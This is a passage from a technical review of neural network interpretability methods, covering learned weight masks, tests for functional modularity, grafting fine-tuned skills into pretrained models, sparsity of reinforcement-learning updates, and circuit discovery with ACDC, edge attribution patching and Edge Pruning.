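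Control tasks test the search directly, since no model has learned a random set of tags in advance. If a mask can make the network produce them, the search can create an ability, and its success on real tags needs an explanation other than the model's knowledge of grammar. *Probing via Prompting (2022)* gives a reason for caution with this test. Like a mask, its probe works through the whole model instead of adding a classifier on top, and it reached 74.5% on random tags, compared with 94.3% on real ones. It was the worst probe in the study by selectivity, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can learn the random tags. When a probe runs through the pretrained model, the model's representations may make any link between words and labels easier to learn. A high score on a control task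 then shows that the search can create an ability with the model's help, but not that it did so on the real task.

The size of the mask sets a firmer limit, because a mask of n bits cannot store more than n bits of information from the training examples. A random choice among 17 tags takes about 4.1 bits, so a 72-bit mask could store the tags of at most 17 words. A mask with one bit per BERT neuron could store tags for about 13,500 words, and a mask with one bit per weight could store them for about 10 million, far more than the vocabulary of any treebank. Cao and colleagues' result with 72 bits is the best evidence that a mask can find a capability already in the network, provided that the classification head did not learn the task itself. Masks with one bit per weight, like those of Zhao and colleagues, are large enough to memorize the tags, so the size limit does not rule out that explanation.

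Even a mask that removes only a tiny share of the weights can carry a lot of information from its training examples. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, Zhang and colleagues describe their method as unlocking hidden capabilities without adding knowledge. Their smallest model scored 5.7 on one benchmark before masking and 59.1 with the binary mask. Before masking, it also scored 49.9 on a set of yes-or-no questions, about what guessing would get. Perhaps it understood the images but didn't answer in the expected form, in which case "unlocking" is the right word. But the mask was trained on the same examples as the fully fine-tuned model, so it could have encoded information from them. Specifying which 0.05% of a million weights to remove takes about 6,200 bits. The language model has roughly half a billion weights, so the mask could hold up to 3 million bits from those examples. Training a mask of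 the same size on shuffled answers would show how much of that capacity the search can use.

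## Whether trained networks contain separate modules for separate functions

A programmer writing a calculator would write separate routines for addition and multiplication, and call the addition routine whenever the program needed a sum. Training may or may not divide a neural network in the same way, and Csordás and colleagues developed their Gumbel-sigmoid masks to find out. They define a functional module as a subnetwork that performs a particular function, such as one subtask of the network's task. They look for specialization, which means that the network uses different weights for different functions, and for reuse, which means that it implements a function once and uses those weights wherever the task calls for that function.

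### Measuring overlap and separation

If masks A and B keep the weights for two functions, there are two common measures of how much they share:

intersection over union (IoU) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

intersection over minimum (IoMin) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|).

IoMin is 1 whenever the smaller set lies inside the larger one. In one experiment by Csordás and colleagues, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the IoU could not exceed 1/3.8, or about 0.26, even if multiplication used every addition weight.

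Unrelated masks also overlap by chance. If two masks each keep a fraction d of the weights, chosen at random, their expected IoU is about d/(2 − d) and their expected IoMin is about d. The expected IoU is therefore 0.43 for masks that keep 60% of the weights and 0.0005 for masks that keep 0.1%. An IoU of 0.1 would be far below chance for the 60% masks and 200 times chance for the 0.1% masks.

Nobody knows how much weight sharing to expect between functions, so Csordás and colleagues rely mainly on performance. In their inverted-mask test, they learn a mask that keeps the weights needed for function A, then invert it and test the remaining weights on both A and a second function, B. If A has its own module, the remaining weights should fail at A but still perform B. The test detects only complete separation, because the remaining weights will fail at both functions if A and B share even a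 few essential weights.

### One network that learned addition twice

To test specialization, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. An extra input specified the operation. To test reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. They used feed-forward networks and LSTMs, which process their input in steps and carry a memory from one step to the next. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score about 1%.

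| Network | Mask learned for | Subnetwork: same function | Subnetwork: other function | Complement: same function | Complement: other function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Addition | 100 | 0 | 13 | 69 |
| Feed-forward | Multiplication | 100 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| LSTM | Addition | 100 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 100 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Feed-forward | Pair 1 | 100 | 1 | 20 | 94 |
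| Feed-forward | Pair 2 | 100 | 1 | 21 | 92 |
| LSTM | Pair 1 | 100 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| LSTM | Pair 2 | 100 | 1 | 2 | 99 |

Addition and multiplication are only partly separate. Each subnetwork performs just its own operation, and the feed-forward subnetwork for addition tends to add even when the input specifies multiplication. But removing either operation's weights badly damages the other, with one exception: the feed-forward network keeps 69% of its multiplication performance without the addition weights. The two operations share the most weights in the first and last layers, where they have the same inputs and outputs.

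The two sums show the opposite pattern. With the weights for pair 1 removed, the LSTM still adds pair 2 perfectly, so it must have learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are. To check that their method can detect reuse, they copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, which made the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The masks for the two pairs then shared nearly all their hidden weights.

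The complement's 2% on pair 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because inverting the mask also cuts pair 1's own input and output connections. In a follow-up, Csordás and colleagues inverted the mask only in the hidden layers. When they reduced the input and output layers to the weights that the full task needs, the LSTM scored 16% on pair 1 and 97% on pair 2. When they left those layers whole, it scored around 90% on both pairs. Other hidden weights could therefore also add pair 1, which suggests that the network contains several redundant adders instead of exactly two.

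The proposed explanation for the lack of reuse is that routing is hard to learn. To use one adder for both pairs of numbers, the network would have to bring both pairs to the same place in the same form, but the weights that move the numbers also transform them. Consistent with this, a network that learned to read handwritten digits under a series of pixel scramblings shared less than 20% of its weights between scramblings while it had spare capacity, even though only the first layer needed to change.

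Csordás and colleagues also tested specialization in image classifiers trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They learned a mask on nine classes, leaving the final ten-class layer unchanged. In a simple network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40–60%, and in the much deeper ResNet-110 the drop was close to 100% for some classes. The other classes lost little accuracy. Without the weights used only for airplanes, the network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. Part of the drop may occur because "airplane" is never the right answer in the nine-class data, so the loss rewards a mask for suppressing that answer as well as for dropping unused weights.

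Dividing a network's wiring does not guarantee that its parts will specialize. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network from two halves, each shown a different digit. The halves needed to exchange only whether their digit was odd or even. By two measures, they began to specialize in their own digits only when fewer than about 1% of the possible connections between them remained. A third measure, based on the location of the weights that a mask kept, rose substantially when fewer than about 11% of those connections remained.

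### Masks trained on easy cases

Csordás and colleagues make a stronger claim about networks trained on SCAN, which is that they probably learned to recognize patterns instead of applying general rules. SCAN is a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network has to translate into moves, in this case JUMP JUMP. In one version of the task, the training commands contain "jump" only on its own, and the test commands combine it with other words. They first trained an LSTM and a small transformer on all kinds of command, then learned masks on the restricted training commands alone. They argue that if the networks applied one rule for "twice" to every verb, the weights used for "walk twice" and "jump" would include all the weights needed for "jump twice". But the masked networks did much worse on the test combinations. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half the weights leading to the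 JUMP output. They found a similar drop in transformers trained on school mathematics when they learned masks on easy problems and tested the masked networks on hard ones.

The mask could also have caused the failure. The sparsity penalty removes every weight that the restricted commands do not need. The task loss also rewards masks that make JUMP less likely in longer commands, because JUMP is never correct in the longer training commands. A network might apply the rule for "twice" to every verb and also contain a smaller circuit that outputs JUMP only for the one-word command. Mask training would then keep the smaller circuit. The experiment shows that part of the network can handle the easy cases without the hard ones, but not that the whole network works that way.

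The result is better evidence that the networks don't reuse modules than that they don't follow rules. Csordás and colleagues point out that a solution can be compositional (built by combining simpler functions) without reusing its modules. A network with a separate copy of the "twice" rule for each verb would follow rules and still fail their test. The masked networks also did better on the new combinations than networks trained only on the restricted commands, so the masks had kept some of what the networks learned from the full training.

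Running the test on a network known to apply rules would help settle the question. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, used such networks to check a different mask method. They wrote programs for copying or reversing a string, compiled them into transformer weights, and recovered every neuron the programs used. If a mask learned on easy cases broke a compiled network too, the failure on SCAN would be little evidence about whether the network trained on SCAN applies rules.

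*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* reports the reverse experiment, with masks trained on the hard cases. It used small transformers trained to translate English into Japanese or into logical formulas. In the training data, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the hard cases, they described indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

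| Task and hard case | Whole network | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Formulas, indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Translation, subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Formulas, subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

The study takes the scores above 90% as a sign that part of the network already contained a method for the new sentences. However, the masks were trained on half of the hard sentences and tested on the other half, and they kept roughly 50–70% of the weights in most layers. The study doesn't compare them with masks trained on a random network, so the search itself may have created some of this ability.

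The better subnetworks did not rely on grammar alone. The study erased chosen information from every layer so that a linear classifier could no longer detect it. Erasing all information about how words group into phrases reduced accuracy on indirect objects to almost zero. Erasing only the information about phrases that describe indirect objects reduced accuracy less, although a solution built on grammar should need that information, so the subnetworks must also have used another method. The translation network had learned this method by epoch 200 of 500. A network can therefore be highly accurate on new combinations while using a partly non-compositional method, and low accuracy on SCAN does not rule out a compositional one.

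### Two rules in one task

Lepori and colleagues looked for modules in networks trained on a single task that combines two rules. In one version, the network sees four images of two shapes each. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touches it, and the network has to pick the odd one out. It could check "inside" and "contact" separately, or compare each image with a stored template for the combination. Other versions use rules about the number of shapes, or about whether verbs and pronouns agree with nouns.

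They learned a mask for one rule, then used one test set where the odd image broke only that rule and a second where it broke only the other rule. If the rules have separate modules, the subnetwork should do better on the first set than on the second, and the complement should do the reverse. The table counts statistically significant results (p < 0.05).

| Model | Subnetwork test | Ablation test | Ablation differs from random network |
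|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Wide ResNet50 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | Not reported |
| BERT-Small | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Passing the subnetwork test in every case is weak evidence for separate modules in ResNet50, because masks on randomly initialized copies gave results that did not differ significantly. Ablation is more informative, because removing the subnetwork selected by such a mask reduced a random ResNet50's accuracy on both rules to chance. In the ablation test, half of the 16 cases show separation. In one ResNet50 task, there was a compact module for contact but no clear module for number. Vision transformers were excluded because they did not learn the tasks well enough.

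Even these counts may be too high, because the settings that Lepori and colleagues chose for each trained network favour separation. They reused those settings on the random networks, but a separate search for settings would have been a fairer control.

Pretraining on text made the separation in BERT-Small more consistent, but pretraining had no clear benefit for ResNet50. This doesn't establish a difference between language and vision, because ResNet50 was pretrained only on images from the tasks themselves.

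These results do not contradict the double-addition experiment, because each rule occurs only once in a task, so the design tests specialization rather than reuse. Mondorf and colleagues come closer to testing reuse. They trained one transformer on ten string operations and learned a mask over its activations for each operation. The circuits for repeating a string, or for swapping its first and last symbols, could also copy a string, and subnetworks made by combining circuits could do further tasks. But all ten operations use the same inputs and outputs, and Csordás and colleagues expect sharing under that condition anyway.

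### Larger models and the limits of overlap

Han and colleagues also measured overlap in their large language models, using attribution scores instead of learned masks. Two tasks from the same domain (language, or formal, social or physical reasoning) shared 12.9% of their top 0.1% of neurons on average, and two from different domains shared 3.0%. The overlap expected by chance is 0.05%, so even the domains are not entirely separate.

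Ablation gave a clearer division, since removing one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The contrast was sharpest for language and weakest for physical reasoning (16.0% and 4.1%) and social reasoning (7.9% and 2.0%). Similar wording within a domain could explain some of the overlap, but the effect remained after controlling for wording, and in GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks, only language was separate from the rest.

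How clear the modules look also depends on how researchers divide up the tasks. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) found no neurons devoted to a single subject in three smaller models, but found some for single languages. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) groups neurons without naming the functions in advance, which Lepori and colleagues' method cannot do, but the researcher still chooses the number of groups. The one large programming module found with 10 groups split into several with 20.

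Two masks with little overlap can serve the same function, since the two adders in the LSTM do the same thing with few weights in common. Low overlap may also be what chance would produce, rather than a sign that two functions use separate weights. In one ResNet50, Lepori and colleagues found an IoU of 0.03–0.12 between "inside" and "number" in the convolutional layers. The masks kept about 27% and 15% of the weights, and random masks of those sizes would have an IoU of about 0.11. In the same layers, three masks for "inside" had IoUs of 0.96 or more with one another, but three for "number" had IoUs of only 0.13–0.37.

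High overlap does not rule out separate functions either. Two functions can use different weights of the same neurons, or different combinations of the same neurons' activations. Suppose one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b, where a and b belong to different functions. Both functions need both neurons, so the IoU is 1, and zeroing either neuron damages both functions. But subtracting the two neurons' average from each leaves b and −b, which removes a and keeps b.

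*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that trained networks contain separate modules for separate functions. Removing chosen directions in activation space, instead of neurons, separated syntax from meaning in language models and content from style in vision models, although the functions used overlapping neurons. A mask over neurons cannot find such modules because it keeps or removes each neuron whole.

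## Locating the skills that fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning changes the weights of a pretrained network that can already do a great deal, and locating a new skill means finding which of those changes produce it. The natural baseline is each weight's pretrained value. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.800 to 0.803, resetting it to 0.800 removes only what fine-tuning added, while setting it to zero also removes the effect of pretraining.

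Grafting uses this baseline. It copies the fine-tuned values of a few weights into the pretrained model and leaves the rest as they were. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, give each weight a mask digit m and compute

w_graft = m × w_ft + (1 − m) × w_pre = w_pre + m × (w_ft − w_pre),

where w_pre is the pretrained value and w_ft the fine-tuned one. They look for a mask with very few ones whose grafted model does the task about as well as the fine-tuned model.

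The search starts from a list of the weights that moved furthest during fine-tuning and corrects it by gradient descent. If b is 1 for weights on the list and 0 for all others, and s is an adjustable score, the mask value is

m = b × (1 − σ(s)) + (1 − b) × σ(s).

The scores start so low that σ(s) is close to 0 and m is close to b. Raising a score moves m from b towards the opposite value, which adds a weight to the list or removes one from it. The search stops after 100 steps, so the mask stays close to the list without a penalty on its size. By the chain rule, the gradient for m is the weight's gradient times w_ft − w_pre, whereas for an ordinary mask it would be the weight's gradient times the whole weight. These differences are tiny, which probably explains the step size of 10 million. These changes to the list matter because grafting only the weights that moved furthest works much less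 well when the graft is small.

### A few thousand weights in RoBERTa

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Each graft contained at most 0.01% of the model's weights, which is fewer than 8,500 weights. The table shows average results for the 12 tasks on which they also trained with 4,096 examples per class. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

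| Tasks | Fine-tuned score | Grafted score | Fine-tuned calibration error | Grafted calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 92.0 | 91.3 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Sentence pairs | 84.3 | 80.9 | 13.2 | 3.6 |

On all 12 tasks, the graft kept more than 95% of the fine-tuned score. With only 64 examples per class, it fell short of that on three of the 13 tasks. These percentages include the accuracy expected from guessing. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, the fine-tuned model scored 88.0 and the graft scored 84.7. The graft kept 96% of the accuracy, but only 91% of the accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing.

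Models with larger grafts were slightly more accurate and much more overconfident. On four tasks, the average calibration error was 2.2 points with 0.01% of the weights grafted, 3.6 with 1% and 8.6 with all of them, while the average score rose only from 86.1 to 88.2. Most of the changes from fine-tuning therefore seem to have raised the model's confidence more than its accuracy.

Grafts sometimes did better on unfamiliar data too. A model fine-tuned on QNLI scored 62.1% on SNLI, a related task with pairs of statements, while its graft scored 80.1%. When Panigrahi and colleagues started again from the pretrained model and trained only the weights in the graft, the new model beat the graft on QNLI but scored 66.4% on SNLI. This model and the graft differ from the pretrained model in the same places, so the graft's advantage on SNLI must depend on the values of those weights as well as their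 location.

To test whether grafts are specific, they fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once and learned a graft for each. The grafts overlapped little, and each mainly helped its own task and a few similar ones. Combining the grafts for a group of tasks recovered around 70% of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added on those tasks and related ones, but not on others. The help between similar tasks was not always mutual. MRPC and QQP both involve recognizing paraphrases, but while the MRPC graft helped with QQP, the QQP graft did not help with MRPC.

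### The skill or the optimizer

A graft works only inside the pretrained model. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the remaining weights to zero instead of their pretrained values, the model failed even when the mask kept 90% of the weights. This failure may be partly due to how they searched for the mask, because Zhao and colleagues got good results from RoBERTa with masks that started with 5% of the weights off. Still, 8,500 weights could hardly process a sentence on their own. The graft contains what fine-tuning added to the ability to process text that the other weights provide.

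The choice of optimizer raises a more serious difficulty. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. In models fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a more common optimizer for language models, Panigrahi and colleagues found no sparse grafts that performed well. A likely reason is that AdamW divides each step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If two weights have steady gradients of 0.1 and 0.001, SGD moves the first 100 times as far, while AdamW moves both about equally. The skill then depends on small changes to many weights. When they added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total distance the weights move, they found sparse grafts again.

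The two optimizers gave similar accuracy, so a model can have the skill whether or not a sparse graft exists. Whether the skill can be localized thus depends partly on how training distributed the changes across the weights. The optimizer is not the only factor, because the model that learned eight tasks together had sparse grafts even with AdamW and no penalty. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that learning many tasks at once makes a model more likely to store them separately.

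BitFit, which trains only a network's biases (the constants added in each layer), shows that a skill can also be stored in different parameters. It scored 87.8 on QNLI, almost the same as full fine-tuning. Yet copying only the biases from an ordinary fine-tuned model made a poor graft, so ordinary fine-tuning does not put the skill there. A sparse graft is therefore good evidence of where one training run made its useful changes, but weak evidence that the skill has to be in those weights.

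### Abilities that fine-tuning hides

Grafting tests whether a few changes are sufficient to add a skill. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) instead removed neurons from fine-tuned models to see whether lost abilities would return. They used small transformers and artificial tasks so they knew what each model had learned in pretraining.

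In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often a letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions in pretraining were about the letter a and 0.1% were about b. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to count b, using data in which many or all of the strings had exactly one more b than a. For those strings, the model could answer correctly by counting a and adding one. After fine-tuning, it counted b well only in strings with this pattern, and it did badly when asked to count a.

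The fine-tuned model could still count a's. Jain and colleagues searched for neurons whose removal would reduce the error on this original task, and pruning 5–15 of them restored the model's performance, while its performance on b fell. They call such neurons a wrapper, meaning a small addition that changes what the model does with an old ability without deleting it. The search can hardly have taught the model to count, because picking 15 neurons out of even 10,000 takes only about 160 bits. A linear probe could also read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's internal activity.

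The result depends on gentle fine-tuning. Pruning so few neurons was enough when the learning rate (the step size) was a hundredth of its pretraining average. At a tenth of that average, the probe recovered the count of *a* less well in models that had rarely been trained to count *b*, which suggests that stronger fine-tuning can damage the ability itself.

They also took models that write simple children's stories and fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. Probes still found information about twists in the models' activity, and a little retraining brought the twists back. These experiments did not locate a wrapper by pruning, so they are stronger evidence that the ability survived than that a few neurons were suppressing it.

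Wrappers would help explain why grafts can be so small. If RoBERTa already represents whether a review is favourable, fine-tuning only has to connect that information to the required answer. Wrappers also complicate ablation experiments, since removing a few neurons may restore an ability by eliminating whatever interferes with it.

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for such interference in larger models by testing whether removing up to three attention heads could improve a model's performance on a task without further training. They zeroed each head in turn, selected the ten whose removal helped most, and tried all 175 combinations of one to three of those heads. They chose the best combination on one set of examples and tested it on another.

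| Model | Arithmetic | Yes-or-no questions | Choosing a continuation | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 70.4 → 83.5 | 82.6 → 84.9 | 75.8 → 77.1 | 50.4 → 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89.5 → 90.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 60.4 → 62.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.0 → 74.3 | 78.7 → 81.3 | 71.6 → 73.8 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

Accuracy rose in all 12 cases, though some gains were small. SmolLM3, for example, solved eight more programming problems out of 500. Its 13-point gain in arithmetic is more convincing, and shows that its other heads could do better than the intact model's score suggested.

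Nguyen and colleagues offer a mathematical model of how such heads might arise. Two tasks share an input u. The right answer to the first task does not depend on u, while the answer to the second includes the term a × u. A model trained equally on both settles on a coefficient of a/2, which gives each task a squared error of a²/4. In their three-head model, training concentrates each input in one randomly chosen head. With probability (2/3)² = 4/9, the head that carries u carries neither of the other two inputs. In that case, removing the head cuts the error on the first task to zero and raises the error on the second to a². The trained coefficient was the best compromise between the tasks, so a head can harm one task without being a flaw in the model as a whole.

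They do not claim that this happened in the language models. The experiment also does not show that fine-tuning created the interference. All three models had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, but the same heads might already have interfered after pretraining. Resetting only those heads to their pretrained values, as in grafting, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

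Developers now widely use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. The model writes answers, receives scores for them, and learns to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten models before and after reinforcement learning, which they defined to include methods that learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same (86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero). Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, left only 6–15% unchanged.

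They call the changed weights a subnetwork, although the model still uses the other weights. The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over nearly all layers, so there was no reasoning region in the usual sense. In two experiments, they repeated the training with all weights outside the subnetwork frozen. The resulting models did at least as well on average as the fully trained models, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in those models.

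The number of weights that fine-tuning changes may depend less on the type of training than on the text it uses. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's weights unchanged, while training Zephyr-7B on preferences about unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that updates are sparse when the training text resembles what the model would already write.

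Later papers trace much of the sparsity to rounding. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a weight has to change by roughly 1/256 of its size before its stored value changes. With a typical update of 0.000003 per step, only weights smaller than about 0.0008 change their stored value in a single step. The paper found that about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small updates can add up until they change the rounded value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same gap between the precise and rounded weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

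In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also object to how Mukherjee and colleagues counted changes. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are only about 0.0000076 apart, so this method could miss a real change. Using a measure that adjusts for the size of the weight, Zhu and colleagues found 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–19% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged, but the updates are often less sparse than in the earlier figures. Most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate.

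Rounding alone does not explain why different training runs change many of the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different algorithms and different data, on mathematics, code and other subjects. In the layer they report, the changed weights had an intersection over union of about 0.58, compared with roughly 0.43 expected by chance.

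This overlap is poor evidence of where a skill is located, because the runs trained different skills. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the pretrained model, whose structure directs updates towards certain weights whatever the task. The overlap disappeared when they rotated the model's internal coordinates without changing its outputs. Rounding may also contribute, since updates to small weights are more likely to survive rounding in every run, and a rotation changes which weights are small.

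Two runs can also change the same weights in different directions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compares the weight updates and concludes that different reinforcement learning runs move the weights in different directions, while supervised runs tend to share directions. It also finds that most of the changes are in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues report that they are spread evenly across layers.

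*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks succeeds with many independent random masks, each of which restricts training to a small set of weights. Successfully training a chosen subset therefore does not show that the subset is special. Some subsets do work worse than others, however. Zhu and colleagues got the worst results when they trained only the weights most closely aligned with each matrix's dominant directions, while training small weights away from those directions closely followed the course of full training.

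## Finding circuits by masking connections

A mask over weights, neurons or heads produces a list of components but does not show how they work together. To find out which component passes information to which, researchers mask the connections between them.

### The model as a graph

In a transformer's computation graph, each node is a component, and each edge is a connection through which one component reads another's output. Bhaskar and colleagues write the output of component i as

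y_i = f_i(y_0 + Σ y_j),

where f_i is the component's own calculation, y_0 is the embedding and the sum runs over the earlier components. The edge from j to i is the term y_j in this sum. Removing node j takes y_j away from every later component, whereas removing the edge takes it away from component i only.

Circuit researchers usually treat each attention head as having three separate inputs. The query and key inputs determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value input determines what information it moves. By this count, GPT-2 has 32,491 edges between the outputs of 157 components (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers) and the inputs that can receive them. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

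Suppose a task needs head A and a later head B. A might supply B with the name to copy, or A and B might each write part of the answer directly to the output. A mask over nodes keeps both heads in either case, but a mask over edges distinguishes the cases by keeping the edge from A to B in the first and the edge from A to the output in the second.

Bhaskar and colleagues found a real example in CodeLlama-13B, Meta's model for writing code, where an edge runs from head 16 of layer 8 to the value input of head 24 of layer 10. In an expression such as "True and False", the earlier head attends from the operator to the first operand, and the later head attends from the second operand to the operator. The later head could therefore get information about the first operand from the operator's position, which would allow the pair to evaluate the expression. Bhaskar and colleagues offer this as a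 hypothesis that needs further tests.

### Greedy removal and first-order scores

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* presents a greedy method called Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC). It starts at the output and works back towards the embedding. At each node, it replaces the incoming edges one at a time with counterfactual values and measures how much the model's output changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC removes the edge.

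ACDC has to run the model at least once per edge, so it needs at least 32,491 runs for GPT-2 and about 3.88 million for CodeLlama-13B. Testing one edge at a time also causes errors. With a threshold of 0.01, 500 removals that each raise the loss by 0.005 could raise it by 2.5 in total, although none of them looks important individually. If two edges do the same job, ACDC removes whichever it tests first.

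Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates the effect of removing every edge at once. It runs the model on the original prompt and on the counterfactual one, then uses a single backward pass to compute

score(j → i) = (ỹ_j − y_j) · ∂L/∂x_i,

where ỹ_j is component j's output on the counterfactual prompt and x_i is the total input to component i. The edges with the largest scores form the circuit.

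This first-order estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly. Suppose a component computes min(x, 2), and the counterfactual lowers x from 5 to 0. The output falls from 2 to 0, but the slope at x = 5 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two values of x. At 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, the slopes are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying it by the change in x, −5, gives the true change in output, −2. Even with averaging, EAP scores each edge with all the other edges switched on, which is another source of error.

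### How Edge Pruning works

In 2023, learned masks over nodes performed worse than ACDC. Bhaskar and colleagues later masked edges instead, in a method called Edge Pruning. It first runs the full model on the counterfactual prompt and stores every component's output.

The model then processes the original prompt with a change to its residual stream. An ordinary stream adds all outputs together, so a later component can't read one and ignore another. Edge Pruning keeps the outputs in a list, called a disentangled residual stream, and builds a separate sum for each reader:

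x_i = Σ [z_ji × y_j + (1 − z_ji) × ỹ_j].

Here z_ji is the mask value for the edge from j to i. At a mask value of 1, the edge delivers the original output y_j, and at 0 it delivers the counterfactual output ỹ_j. During training, the mask values follow the hard concrete distribution, so they can lie in between. For example, if y_j is 3, ỹ_j is 1 and the mask value is 0.75, the edge delivers 2.5.

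The loss is the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the full model's, plus the Lagrangian term that pushes sparsity towards its target. Because the masked model is trained to match the full model's predictions, a circuit should reproduce the full model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

With edge masks alone, the search often got stuck at low sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore gave each node a mask value too, and multiplied each edge's mask value by that of its source node. Switching off a node then removes all its outgoing edges.

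### Results on GPT-2 and on compiled programs

The table adds ACDC and a much larger dataset to the earlier comparison on GPT-2 with 96.6% of the edges removed. The task was indirect object identification (naming the recipient), using 30 sentence templates. All runs used the same type of GPU.

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
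| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning takes hardly any longer with more data because the number of training steps stays fixed. Its advantage was smaller on a single-template version of one task and on choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, perhaps because simple approximations work well enough on these tasks.

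Edge Pruning's best-known result is a circuit with 1.2% of the edges that was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 2.65 times as many (3.2%). However, both circuits probably reproduce the model badly, since ACDC's divergence at nearly the same sparsity was 0.92, worse than the 0.69 from choosing between the two names at random. The comparison at equal size is better evidence for Edge Pruning, whose divergence was 0.25 against ACDC's 0.92.

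Bhaskar and colleagues also removed each edge of a circuit in turn, once from the circuit and once from the full model. The edges that mattered to the full model also mattered to the circuit. Some edges mattered only to the circuit, which could mean that the full model has backups the circuit lacks. The researchers advise checking anything learned from a circuit against the full model.

Edge Pruning was tested on two short programs compiled into transformers, where the correct circuit is known. One program computes the share of x's in the text so far, and the other reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly. The transformers have only two and three layers, though, and the penalty for the list-reversing one was hard to set until the search ran for 6,000 steps. Compiled networks also probably lack the redundancy that makes trained networks hard to analyse.

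### One task, two ways of asking

Bhaskar and colleagues then used the method on CodeLlama-13B to test whether a model does a task the same way when given an instruction as when given worked examples. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Each search took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Circuit | Edges | With an instruction | With three examples |
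|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.88 million | 82.00 | 89.25 |
| Found with the instruction | 1,041 | 79.25 | 74.50 |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75 | 87.25 |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50 | 68.25 |

Both circuits keep less than 0.04% of the edges and score within 2.75 points of the full model on the prompts used to find them. But the instruction circuit gives the same answer as the full model on only 90% of expressions, and the other circuit does so on 91%.

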